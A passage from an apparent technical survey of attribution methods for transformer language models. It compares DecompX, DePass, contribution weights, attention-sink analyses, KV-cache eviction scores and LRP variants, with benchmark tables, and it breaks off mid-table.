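| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

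The classification head matters most on every dataset, and removing it more than halves the result on SST-2. However, this ablation also discards the sign of each token's contribution. Without the head there are no class scores, so Modarressi and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of their terms in the final CLS vector, and lengths have no sign. A word that counts against the predicted class can then rank near the top, and masking it makes the model more confident. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their class scores would show how much of the gain comes from the sign alone, but the ablations do not include this.

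Including the feed-forward networks gives the second-largest improvement, although it adds almost nothing on QNLI. It helps DecompX more than GlobEnc, whose result rose by only 0.005 to 0.035, possibly because a network can change what a token's term implies about the class without much changing the term's length. Leaving out the biases slightly improves the result on three of the four datasets, so they are useful for making the scores add up rather than for improving the ranking.

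Comparing DecompX without the head to GlobEnc with feed-forward networks isolates the effect of carrying vectors instead of using rollout. Carrying vectors improves the result by 0.03 to 0.06 on three datasets but lowers it by 0.04 on SST-2, which only partly supports Modarressi and colleagues' description of the benefit as clear. The greater benefit is indirect, because carrying vectors lets DecompX include the head, a classifier that needs a vector as input, while rollout produces only numbers.

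### Memory and scope

DecompX needs no gradients, but for a text of $n$ tokens it must hold $n^2$ vectors where the model holds $n$. At BERT's limit of 512 tokens, that is 262,144 vectors. Each has 3,072 numbers inside the feed-forward network, so storing them at 32-bit precision takes 3.2 gigabytes for one step of one layer. A text half as long needs a quarter of the memory.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX only on English text classification with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They lacked the computing resources to evaluate GPT-2 or T5, and they advise further tests before anyone relies on the method for other languages or tasks.

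### Decomposed vectors in large language models

Oh and Schuler had independently developed a similar decomposition for text generators. They subtracted a token's contribution from the scores for all possible next words and recalculated the probabilities, which estimates the token's effect without running the model again. In the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. The most influential words were mainly those that often occur with the predicted word, followed by those linked to it grammatically or referring to the same person or thing.

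The sum can also be almost exact in much newer models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to hold selected parts of the computation fixed so that, for one particular text, the model becomes a linear function of its input vectors. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this function reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But a correct total does not show that the division among tokens is right, as we saw with the single neuron.

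Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, applied the approach to Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method can start from input tokens, as DecompX does, but also from attention heads, neurons or chosen directions in a layer's vectors. It differs most from DecompX in the feed-forward network, where it divides each neuron's output $\phi(S)$ with a softmax:

$$\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_l e^{a_l}}\,\phi(S)$$

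For the neuron with inputs 3 and −2, A would get 0.84 and B about 0.01, so B receives slight credit for an output it reduced. A token that supplies nothing also gets a share, because $e^0=1$. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and defend it by its results. On factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", they removed the top 10 percent of tokens from the input of Llama-2-7B. The probability of the correct answer fell by 81 percent with the softmax and by 59 percent with a linear rule like DecompX's. It is unclear why a rule that cannot record opposition should work better. Perhaps most of these prompts depend on one or two words that support the answer, so ignoring the words that oppose it does little harm.

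Hong and colleagues also used DePass to find misleading words. They gave models a false statement before a question and trained a simple classifier to detect untruthfulness from the internal vectors. They then used DePass to trace the classifier's output back to the input tokens and masked those that contributed most. With the false statement unmasked, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 10 percent of the questions in CounterFact, a set of factual prompts. Masking the tokens at positions the classifier flagged raised this to 33 percent, and masking the tokens found by DePass raised it to 56 percent. DePass did better than masking the flagged tokens for all six models on CounterFact, but for only four of the six on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

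An outside comparison was less favourable. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, set the input vectors of selected tokens to zero in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each method by how much probability the correct answer kept when only the top-ranked tokens remained, minus how much it kept when those tokens were missing:

| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
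|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass did worse than plain attention weights on all three tasks, and worse than random scores on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they removed tokens by zeroing their vectors, whereas Hong and colleagues deleted them from the prompt. Even so, the film review result suggests that DePass's success on short factual prompts does not carry over to longer texts.

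Layer-wise Target Propagation also addresses the cost. Once the non-linear parts are fixed, the rest of the model acts on an input vector $x$ like a matrix $M$, and the score for a word with output vector $t$ can be grouped in two ways:

$$(xM)\,t^\top=x\,(Mt^\top)$$

DecompX and DePass compute the left side by carrying a separate vector forward for each input token. Jantsch and colleagues compute the right side by carrying one vector, $t$, backward through the model and then multiplying the result by each token's input vector. Their method took 129 seconds on the questions about a passage, compared with 5,452 seconds for DePass.

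Besides running in reverse, their method differs from DecompX by also assigning credit to the queries and keys that determine the attention weights. DecompX takes those weights as given. In current models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the token's vector, so there is no single curve to replace with a line. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the whole output of 6 could be credited to either one. Jantsch and colleagues give each factor half of the credit. Within attention, they give half to the values and half to the queries and keys together. They chose equal splits because these gave the most stable results across their tests.

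## Contribution weights: direction as well as length in large language models

Value-weighted attention scores a token by the full length of its vector, even if another token's vector cancels it. DecompX avoids this problem by carrying vectors through the whole model, but it needs a lot of memory. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) use less memory by working within a single attention layer, where they score each token by how far its vector extends in the direction of the output. In removal tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score identified important tokens better than attention weights or vector lengths did. They also conclude that attention sinks actively suppress information, but their evidence for this is weaker.

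### Projecting a token onto the output

The contribution weight of token $j$ in one head is the dot product of its weighted vector with the head's output, divided by the output's squared length:

$$c^h_{i,j}=\frac{\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(x_j)\,(z_i^h)^\top}{\|z_i^h\|^2}$$

Geometrically, this is the fraction of the output's length that the token supplies. The weighted vectors of all the tokens add up to the output, so the contribution weights add up to 1:

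$$\sum_j c^h_{i,j}=\frac{z_i^h\,(z_i^h)^\top}{\|z_i^h\|^2}=1$$

Unlike attention weights, they can be negative. A dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the contribution weight has three factors:

$$c^h_{i,j}=\alpha^h_{i,j}\cdot\frac{\|f^h(x_j)\|}{\|z_i^h\|}\cdot\cos\big(f^h(x_j),\,z_i^h\big)$$

Value-weighted attention uses the first factor and the token's length. The cosine is positive if the token reinforces the output, negative if it opposes the output, and zero if the two are perpendicular. In the three-token example, without the residual connection, the factors are:

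| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.41 | −0.90 | −30% |
| B | 0.1 | 9.86 | 0.90 | 89% |
| C | 0.1 | 4.93 | 0.82 | 41% |

Token A, which receives 80 percent of the attention, opposes the output. Value-weighted attention gave it a positive share of 18 percent.

To see where the negative score comes from, write $t_j$ for token $j$'s weighted vector and multiply out the dot product:

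$$t_j\,(z_i^h)^\top=\|t_j\|^2+\sum_{k\ne j}t_j\,t_k^\top$$

A's own squared length adds 0.08, but its overlap with B subtracts 0.24 and its overlap with C subtracts 0.06. The total is −0.22, and dividing by the output's squared length of 0.74 gives −0.30. Each overlap between two tokens counts twice in the output's squared length, and the formula assigns half to each token, as Shapley values for the squared length would. This equal split doesn't show whether A cancels B or B cancels A.

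A token with a contribution weight of zero can still change the output's direction, because contribution weights describe what each token adds to the output's length. Suppose one token supplies (1, 1) and another supplies (0, −1). The output is (1, 0), so the second token has a contribution weight of zero. Without it, the output would be (1, 1), which points 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) had already used the formula in *How to Dissect a Muppet* to divide BERT's vectors among four sources instead of among tokens. Attention's share averaged no more than 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward networks supplied 0.4 or more in most layers.

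For a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone project each vector onto the combined output of all the heads. The weights then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together, and a head whose output opposes that of the others can have a negative total. They used this version in their main tests.

### Removal tests

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four scores: the attention weight, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. For every head and layer, they averaged each token's score over the token's own position and all later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero throughout the model and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, removing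 the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom tokens should raise it very little.

The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the main texts were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. Attention weights generally did worst. Including length improved the results, and adding direction improved them most. The results are shown as curves, without exact figures. The order was the same on educational web pages, except that attention weights did unusually well on DeepSeek-7B when only a few top tokens were removed. The advantage of contribution weights was smaller when a single ranking covered all layers.

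In Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also preserved accuracy at higher removal rates on question-answering tasks, including MMLU's exam questions and BoolQ's yes/no questions.

Because the tests used absolute values, a token with a contribution weight of −30 percent ranked level with one at 30 percent. The improvement must therefore come from giving less weight to vectors nearly perpendicular to the output, not from distinguishing tokens that add to the output from those that work against it. This makes sense when many tokens are removed at once, because changes in different directions partly cancel, while changes along the output add up. When only one vector is removed, the output changes by exactly that vector's length, which is what value-weighted attention measures.

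The comparison doesn't include any gradient methods or ALTI, which also uses direction. So the tests show that using direction as well as length works better than using length alone, but not that contribution weights are the best way to use direction.

A second limitation is that the main tests protected attention sinks from removal. Cunningham and Muça Cirone counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity to the special token that opens the text was above 0.95. They reasoned that sinks carry no meaning and would distort a test of which words matter. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while taking out those with the largest contribution weights did more gradual damage.

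They read this as an error in the attention weights. But in the main test, a score is better if removing its top tokens does more harm, so the collapse would count in favor of attention weights. Both readings are reasonable, because a sink may carry no information about the text and still be essential to the model's operation. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also degraded early when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed, because most of the scores ranked some of its sinks near the bottom.

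### Which factor matters most

To find out which factor accounts for most of the differences between tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone predicted the contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B from one or two factors at a time. The share of variance explained on the web pages was:

| Factors | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
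| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For ordinary tokens, the attention weight explains less than half of the variance. Adding the value vector's length helps somewhat, and adding its direction helps far more. The mathematics problems gave almost the same figures. Direction matters partly because the cosine between a value vector and the layer's output averages only about 0.01, so tokens with similar attention weights can contribute in quite different directions.

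All three factors together would explain the score completely, by definition, so the table describes the score but doesn't test it. The cosine also partly depends on attention, because a token with a large attention weight pulls the output towards its own vector, which raises the token's cosine.

Including direction also makes the contributions more concentrated. With the first token excluded, the average entropy in Llama-3.1-8B is 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for value-weighted attention and 2.27 for contribution weights. The drop from 2.61 to 2.27 is roughly equivalent to spreading influence evenly over 10 tokens instead of 14.

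The first token behaves differently, since its attention weight says almost nothing about its contribution. Its average scores in three Llama models were:

| Model | Attention weight | Value-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| 3B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| 8B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token receives 71 percent of the attention but supplies only 14 percent of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone say that direction lowers the first token's share further than length alone, but in the 1B model the contribution weight is well above the value-weighted figure. The rows for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so perhaps only one model supports their claim. The columns are also not strictly comparable, because the first two average over heads and the third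 sums over them.

The high figure for the 1B model may be genuine. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* recorded which token supplied the longest weighted vector in each head. In 60 percent of Llama-3.2-1B's heads, that token was most often the sink, even though the sink's value vector is short. Most heads in Llama-2-7B had no such dominant token.

### Are attention sinks passive?

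*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest attention weight in 98 percent of heads. The usual explanation is the no-op also described in BERT, in which the token has a short value vector, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

There is theoretical support for this view. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must act only when a trigger appears. A single softmax layer can solve it almost perfectly only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed sink whenever the trigger is absent. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that such a sink must have a short vector. If it receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer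 than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\|f(x_{\text{sink}})\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For example, if the sink gets 90 percent of the attention and the output is at most 5 percent as long as the longest value vector, the sink's own value vector can be at most 17 percent as long as the longest one.

Real sinks have short but nonzero vectors. In five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found that the typical sink's vector had 5 to 30 percent of the usual length and pointed slightly away from the others, with a typical cosine of −0.1 to −0.2.

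Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a similar cosine between the sink and other tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, about −0.2, while the other tokens had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. A head gives small attention weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up because they point in somewhat similar directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone infer that the sink, which points the other way, actively subtracts this unwanted drift.

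They offer three pieces of evidence. First, as a head gives more attention to the sink, the length of its output follows a convex curve, and the minimum comes before the sink has all the attention. Let $s$ be the sink's vector, $w$ the average of the other tokens' vectors weighted by their attention, and $\alpha$ the attention to the sink. Then

$$\|\alpha s+(1-\alpha)w\|^2=\alpha^2\|s\|^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s\,w^\top+(1-\alpha)^2\|w\|^2$$

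This curve is convex for any two different vectors because its second derivative, $2\|s-w\|^2$, is positive. Its minimum comes before full attention even if $s$ is perpendicular to $w$. So neither the convexity nor the position of the minimum shows that the sink opposes the other tokens.

A calculation with typical values gives an idea of how much opposition can do. Suppose that the ordinary vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, and that a head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many of them. The table gives the length of the output for three kinds of sink:

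| Attention to the sink | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.2, cosine −0.2 with the others | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Length 0.2, perpendicular to the others | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Length 0 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |

Most of the shortening happens whichever of the three sinks is used, because attention moves from long vectors to a short one. The opposing sink shortens the output slightly more than a zero vector does when it has less than two thirds of the attention. Above that, the zero vector shortens it more, and the first token in Llama-3.1-8B is above that level, with 71 percent of the attention on average. Opposition is better suited to removing the direction that the other tokens share. In this example, it cancels that direction completely when the sink has 83 percent of the attention. Opposition is therefore plausible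 as a correction for drift, but not as the reason outputs are short.

The second piece of evidence is that, without the sink's vector, a head's short outputs all fall within a cone around the other tokens' average direction. This is unsurprising, because each output is then a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors, and the cone is defined to contain nine tenths of those vectors.

The third piece of evidence, an intervention, is the most convincing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. If the vector were only a placeholder, removing it should have done little harm. Still, the vector could matter without opposing anything, since later layers may have come to depend on it as they would on a fixed bias. The first token also attends only to itself, so shrinking its value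 vector changes that token's own representation and perhaps the attention it receives in later layers. A sharper test would keep the value vector's length and turn it perpendicular to the others, but they do not report one.

Experiments on other kinds of model show that a sink need not oppose anything. *One Token Is Enough* describes adding a sink token to diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 44.7 to 55.5 percent. Fixing the added token's value vector at zero gave 55.7 percent, and results on four other benchmarks also changed little.

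Fesser and colleagues found that in image models, some sinks are no-ops and others broadcast a shared vector to many positions. Setting the value vectors of the no-op sinks to zero made little difference, but giving them ordinary value vectors was disruptive. The broadcasting sinks had value vectors of normal length, and removing their contribution changed the model's internal vectors.

An attention map alone also does not show how much a sink affects the output, because the same attention pattern can have different effects in different language models that process images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several model families, sinks within the image receive 29 to 77 percent of the attention to the image but supply only 3 to 16 percent of the output's length. Removing their contribution hardly changes the output's direction, with a cosine of at least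 0.98 between the old and new vectors. In Google's Gemma 4, however, the sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution lowers the cosine to between 0.02 and 0.67.

### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

Value vectors can also help save memory. While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word, and this key-value cache grows with the text. In Phi-3-mini, a small model whose weights take up only 7 gigabytes, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 gigabytes (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026, *DropKV*). Many methods therefore discard the tokens that seem least important. The early ones judged importance by attention weights alone.

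Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied the attention each token received by the L1 length of its value vector. With half of the cache, this beat two attention-only methods on 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks, depending on the method and model. They had to make an exception for the first tokens, which are attention sinks, because their short value vectors give them low scores but discarding them does serious damage.

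Large value vectors are especially important in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-4B on the GSM8K problems with a cache that held 512 tokens plus a small buffer of recent ones. Choosing which tokens to keep by attention gave 64.3 percent correct answers, compared with 88.4 percent for the full cache. Reserving half of the space for the largest value vectors raised this to 80.5 percent. When they discarded the largest vectors instead, accuracy fell to 14.3 percent, compared with 53 percent when tokens were chosen at random, and the model often repeated itself without reaching an answer.

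The trouble with sinks arises because discarding a token differs from setting its value vector to zero. Once the token is gone, softmax divides its attention among the remaining tokens. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, worked out the exact effect. Every other attention weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_j)$, so the output $z$ of the head changes to

$$z'=\frac{z-\alpha_jf(x_j)}{1-\alpha_j},\qquad \|z'-z\|=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,\|z-f(x_j)\|$$

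The effect depends on the distance between the token's value vector and the output, and so on direction as well as length. In the three-token example, the two ways of removing a token give very different results:

| Token | Contribution weight | Change if its value vector becomes zero | Change if the model discards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30% | 0.28 | 4.76 |
| B | 89% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| C | 41% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

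Discarding A changes the output by far the most, even though its own vector adds little. A holds 80 percent of the attention, so without it the weights on the long vectors of B and C each rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Conversely, discarding a token that contributes a lot can leave the output unchanged. If two tokens have identical value vectors and each gets half the attention, each contributes half of the output, but discarding either one changes nothing.

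Goel and colleagues used the formula to adjust three existing methods, and improved average results on long-text tasks in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. *PeekKV* (2026) starts from the same formula. Zhang and colleagues do too, and add up the squared changes for the last eight tokens of the prompt. Such scores treat each token separately, although the effects of discarding several tokens can cancel out. Finding the best set of tokens is computationally intractable, but in small cases where Zhang and colleagues could check every set, their choice typically changed the output by at most 16 percent more than the best one.

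They tested the method on RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-text tasks, with 128,000 tokens and 5 percent of the cache. SnapKV uses attention alone, and AnDPro is an earlier method that includes value vectors:

| Model | SnapKV | AnDPro | DropKV | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 76.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 77.7 | 81.4 | 85.4 | 89.0 |

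DropKV recovers 46 to 69 percent of what SnapKV loses, but nearly all of its advantage over SnapKV comes from two of the eleven tasks, both of which require finding a specific item hidden in a long text. In Qwen, the score on one of these rose from 16 to 82 percent. On LongBench, which has more realistic tasks such as summarizing reports and answering questions about documents, DropKV's lead over the best competing method was less than one point for each model.

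## What is lost by holding the attention pattern fixed

Value-weighted attention, GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX and contribution weights all take the attention weights as given and credit each token for what it passes on under those weights. Even Value Zeroing keeps the original weights. But the weights depend on the text, so a token can change the output without passing anything on, by changing how much attention other tokens receive. Some methods try to credit tokens for this influence, but in a 2025 test on BERT, a method that ignored it came closer to the measured effect of removing words than one that estimated it.

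### A token that only directs attention

Suppose a text contains "Anna" and "Paris" and ends with the question word "who". One head computes the output at "who". Before the softmax, the score between the query of "who" and the key of "Anna" is 2, and the scores for the keys of "Paris" and "who" are 0. The attention weights are therefore 0.79 for "Anna" and 0.11 for each of the other two words. The transformed value vectors are (1, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 0) for "who", so the output is (0.79, 0.11). Let the model's score for answering with the person be the output's first number minus its second, which is 0.68.

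If the last word were "where", whose query scores 2 against Paris's key instead, the score would be −0.68. If the last word's vector were zero, all three weights would be equal and the score would be 0. The last word decides the answer, yet its value-weighted attention and its contribution weight are both zero. Value Zeroing would show no effect either, because the word's value vector is already zero. The residual connection preserves the word's old vector, but DecompX also gives the word a score of zero if the classifier uses only these two dimensions and the old vector is zero in both.

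In a deeper model, a word anywhere in the text can determine where a later layer attends, because an early layer can copy it to another position, where it shapes the later layer's query. DecompX tracks the copied vector but does not attribute the change in attention to it. Tokens can also redirect attention through their keys, as sinks do when they draw weight away from all other tokens.

### Two rules for passing credit back

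The main dispute over this assumption concerns layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start with the model's score for a class and pass it backward until it reaches the input. In a linear step with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, each output passes its share of the score, called relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

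The total stays the same, except for what biases absorb. Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors. Later papers call this rule CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". Ali and colleagues had found that gradient-times-input scores don't preserve the total in an attention head, because the attention scores that determine the weights vary together with the vectors that the weights multiply. As a result, some heads count for too much or too little. If CP-LRP also treats each neuron as DecompX does, the two methods give the same scores apart from the biases, since CP-LRP computes backward what DecompX computes forward.

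Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead gave half of the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. Their method then sends the second half back through the softmax. If $s_j$ is token $j$'s score before the softmax and $R(\alpha_j)$ is the relevance of its attention weight, then

$$R(s_j)=s_j\Big(R(\alpha_j)-\alpha_j\sum_l R(\alpha_l)\Big)$$

The query and the key each receive half of $R(s_j)$. The formula amounts to gradient-times-input for the softmax alone. In the example, the two rules give:

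| Token | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Drop in score if the token's vector becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.79 | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| Paris | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| who | 0 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

AttnLRP gives "who" some credit, but less than a fifth of its effect. The shortfall grows as attention becomes more concentrated. If the query scored 4 against Anna's key instead of 2, zeroing "who" would lower the score by 0.95, but AttnLRP would give the word only 0.05. This is because the rule measures only the effect of small changes, and when one weight is close to 1, a small change in the attention scores hardly changes the softmax output.

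### The case for including the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP gives no relevance to queries and keys, so it cannot explain what those parts of the model do. Their own rule, AttnLRP, loses some relevance in the softmax. They defend this loss by arguing that the equal weights a softmax produces when all its inputs are zero act like a bias, which should absorb part of the total relevance. Two alternative rules that returned all the relevance to the inputs were unstable. On a passage about Mount Everest, they produced scores of up to 10¹⁵ in LLaMA 2, whereas the scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

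Their main evidence comes from replacing CP-LRP's rules with their own in one type of layer after another. For LLaMA 2-7B, they removed tokens in order of relevance, once from the least relevant and once from the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For Mixtral 8x7B, they checked how often the top-ranked token belonged to the correct answer in SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. Higher is better in every column:

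| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and feed-forward networks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| The same and routing layers | – | – | 0.96 |

The attention rule helps in all three cases, but it accounts for only about half of AttnLRP's advantage in LLaMA 2 and slightly less than half in Mixtral. The rest comes from the feed-forward networks, which in these models also multiply two input-dependent numbers, and from Mixtral's routing layers, which choose the networks that process each token. The SQuAD test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since it assumes that the model relied on the words people would point to.

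The attention rule matters much less in image models. On ViT-B-16, AttnLRP scored 6.19 in the removal test and an improved version of CP-LRP scored 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in such models when efficiency is a priority.

### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) challenges AttnLRP on two grounds. One is that the method violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same explanation.

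Their proof is a counterexample. Let $y=x_1x_2x_3$, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two, and AttnLRP splits the relevance equally at each multiplication:

| Order | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both networks compute the same function, but the scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are swapped. In both, setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0. If a network multiplied all three numbers in a single step, the general rule of Achtibat and colleagues would give each input 8, which is also its Shapley value.

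To test whether the problem matters in practice, You et al. trained image classifiers with linear attention, which has no softmax, on small pictures of handwritten digits. Without a softmax, a model can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors, and get the same result. AttnLRP's scores should therefore match across the two versions, but their correlation was only 0.79. The two sets of scores also had correlations of just 0.07 and −0.07 with the effect of removing single pixels. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removal, so an explanation can be the same for equivalent computations and still not be faithful.

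The proof concerns the equal split, not the softmax rule. An ordinary Transformer applies the softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The proof does show that equal splitting is a convention, and so is CP-LRP's rule of giving all the relevance to the value. Earlier work found that LRP also violates invariance in other kinds of layer, so switching to CP-LRP does not guarantee invariance.

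### The comparison with leave-one-out

The second challenge concerns the softmax. You and colleagues compared both rules with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the score of the predicted class. They used BERT-base models fine-tuned on the film review sentences of SST and on the longer IMDB reviews, and removed each token by hiding it from attention. They calculated the correlation for each text and then averaged it. They also ran a masking test that compares removing the lowest-ranked tokens first with removing the highest-ranked first. Higher is better in every column:

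| Method | Leave-one-out, SST | Leave-one-out, IMDB | Masking, SST | Masking, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two rules are practically tied on IMDB. In the masking test, AttnLRP does better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB. Leave-one-out does worse than both rules there, and much worse on IMDB. One likely reason is that many words in a long review carry the same information. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a weak standard on IMDB.

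You and colleagues suggest two reasons why the softmax rule goes wrong. It can spread relevance over tokens that receive equal attention by default, and a linear approximation misses the large effect of removing a token. To locate the error, they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, switching in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from switching in all twelve, while switching in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly, since switching in the first eight layers raised the correlation from AttnLRP's 0.25 to 0.30, while switching in the last three lowered it to 0.21.

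The comparison doesn't isolate the softmax completely, because CP-LRP drops the equal split as well as the softmax rule.

### Consequences for value-weighted scores

The SST result is encouraging for methods that hold the attention pattern fixed. Hiding a token forces the softmax to redistribute its attention, so leave-one-out scores include an influence that CP-LRP ignores. CP-LRP still agreed better with leave-one-out, so ignoring redirected attention can evidently be better than estimating it badly.

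Redirected attention may still be important. A correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the leave-one-out scores unexplained, and some of that may come from words like "who" in the example. The paper does not include a direct test, which would remove each token twice, once with the attention weights frozen and once with them free to change, and compare the results.

The result also applies more directly to DecompX than to value-weighted attention or GlobEnc. Like CP-LRP, DecompX traces signed contributions through all layers to the score of a class. The other two methods use lengths instead, so the success of CP-LRP is weak evidence about either.

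### Conflicting results from other models

Earlier in 2025, a comparison on grammatical agreement had favored AttnLRP on BERT. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used each method to explain why models preferred a singular or plural verb, and checked how highly it ranked the verb's subject. The table gives the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranked the subject first would score 1. LRP here means the version that holds attention weights fixed, as ALTI-Logit also does.

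| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |

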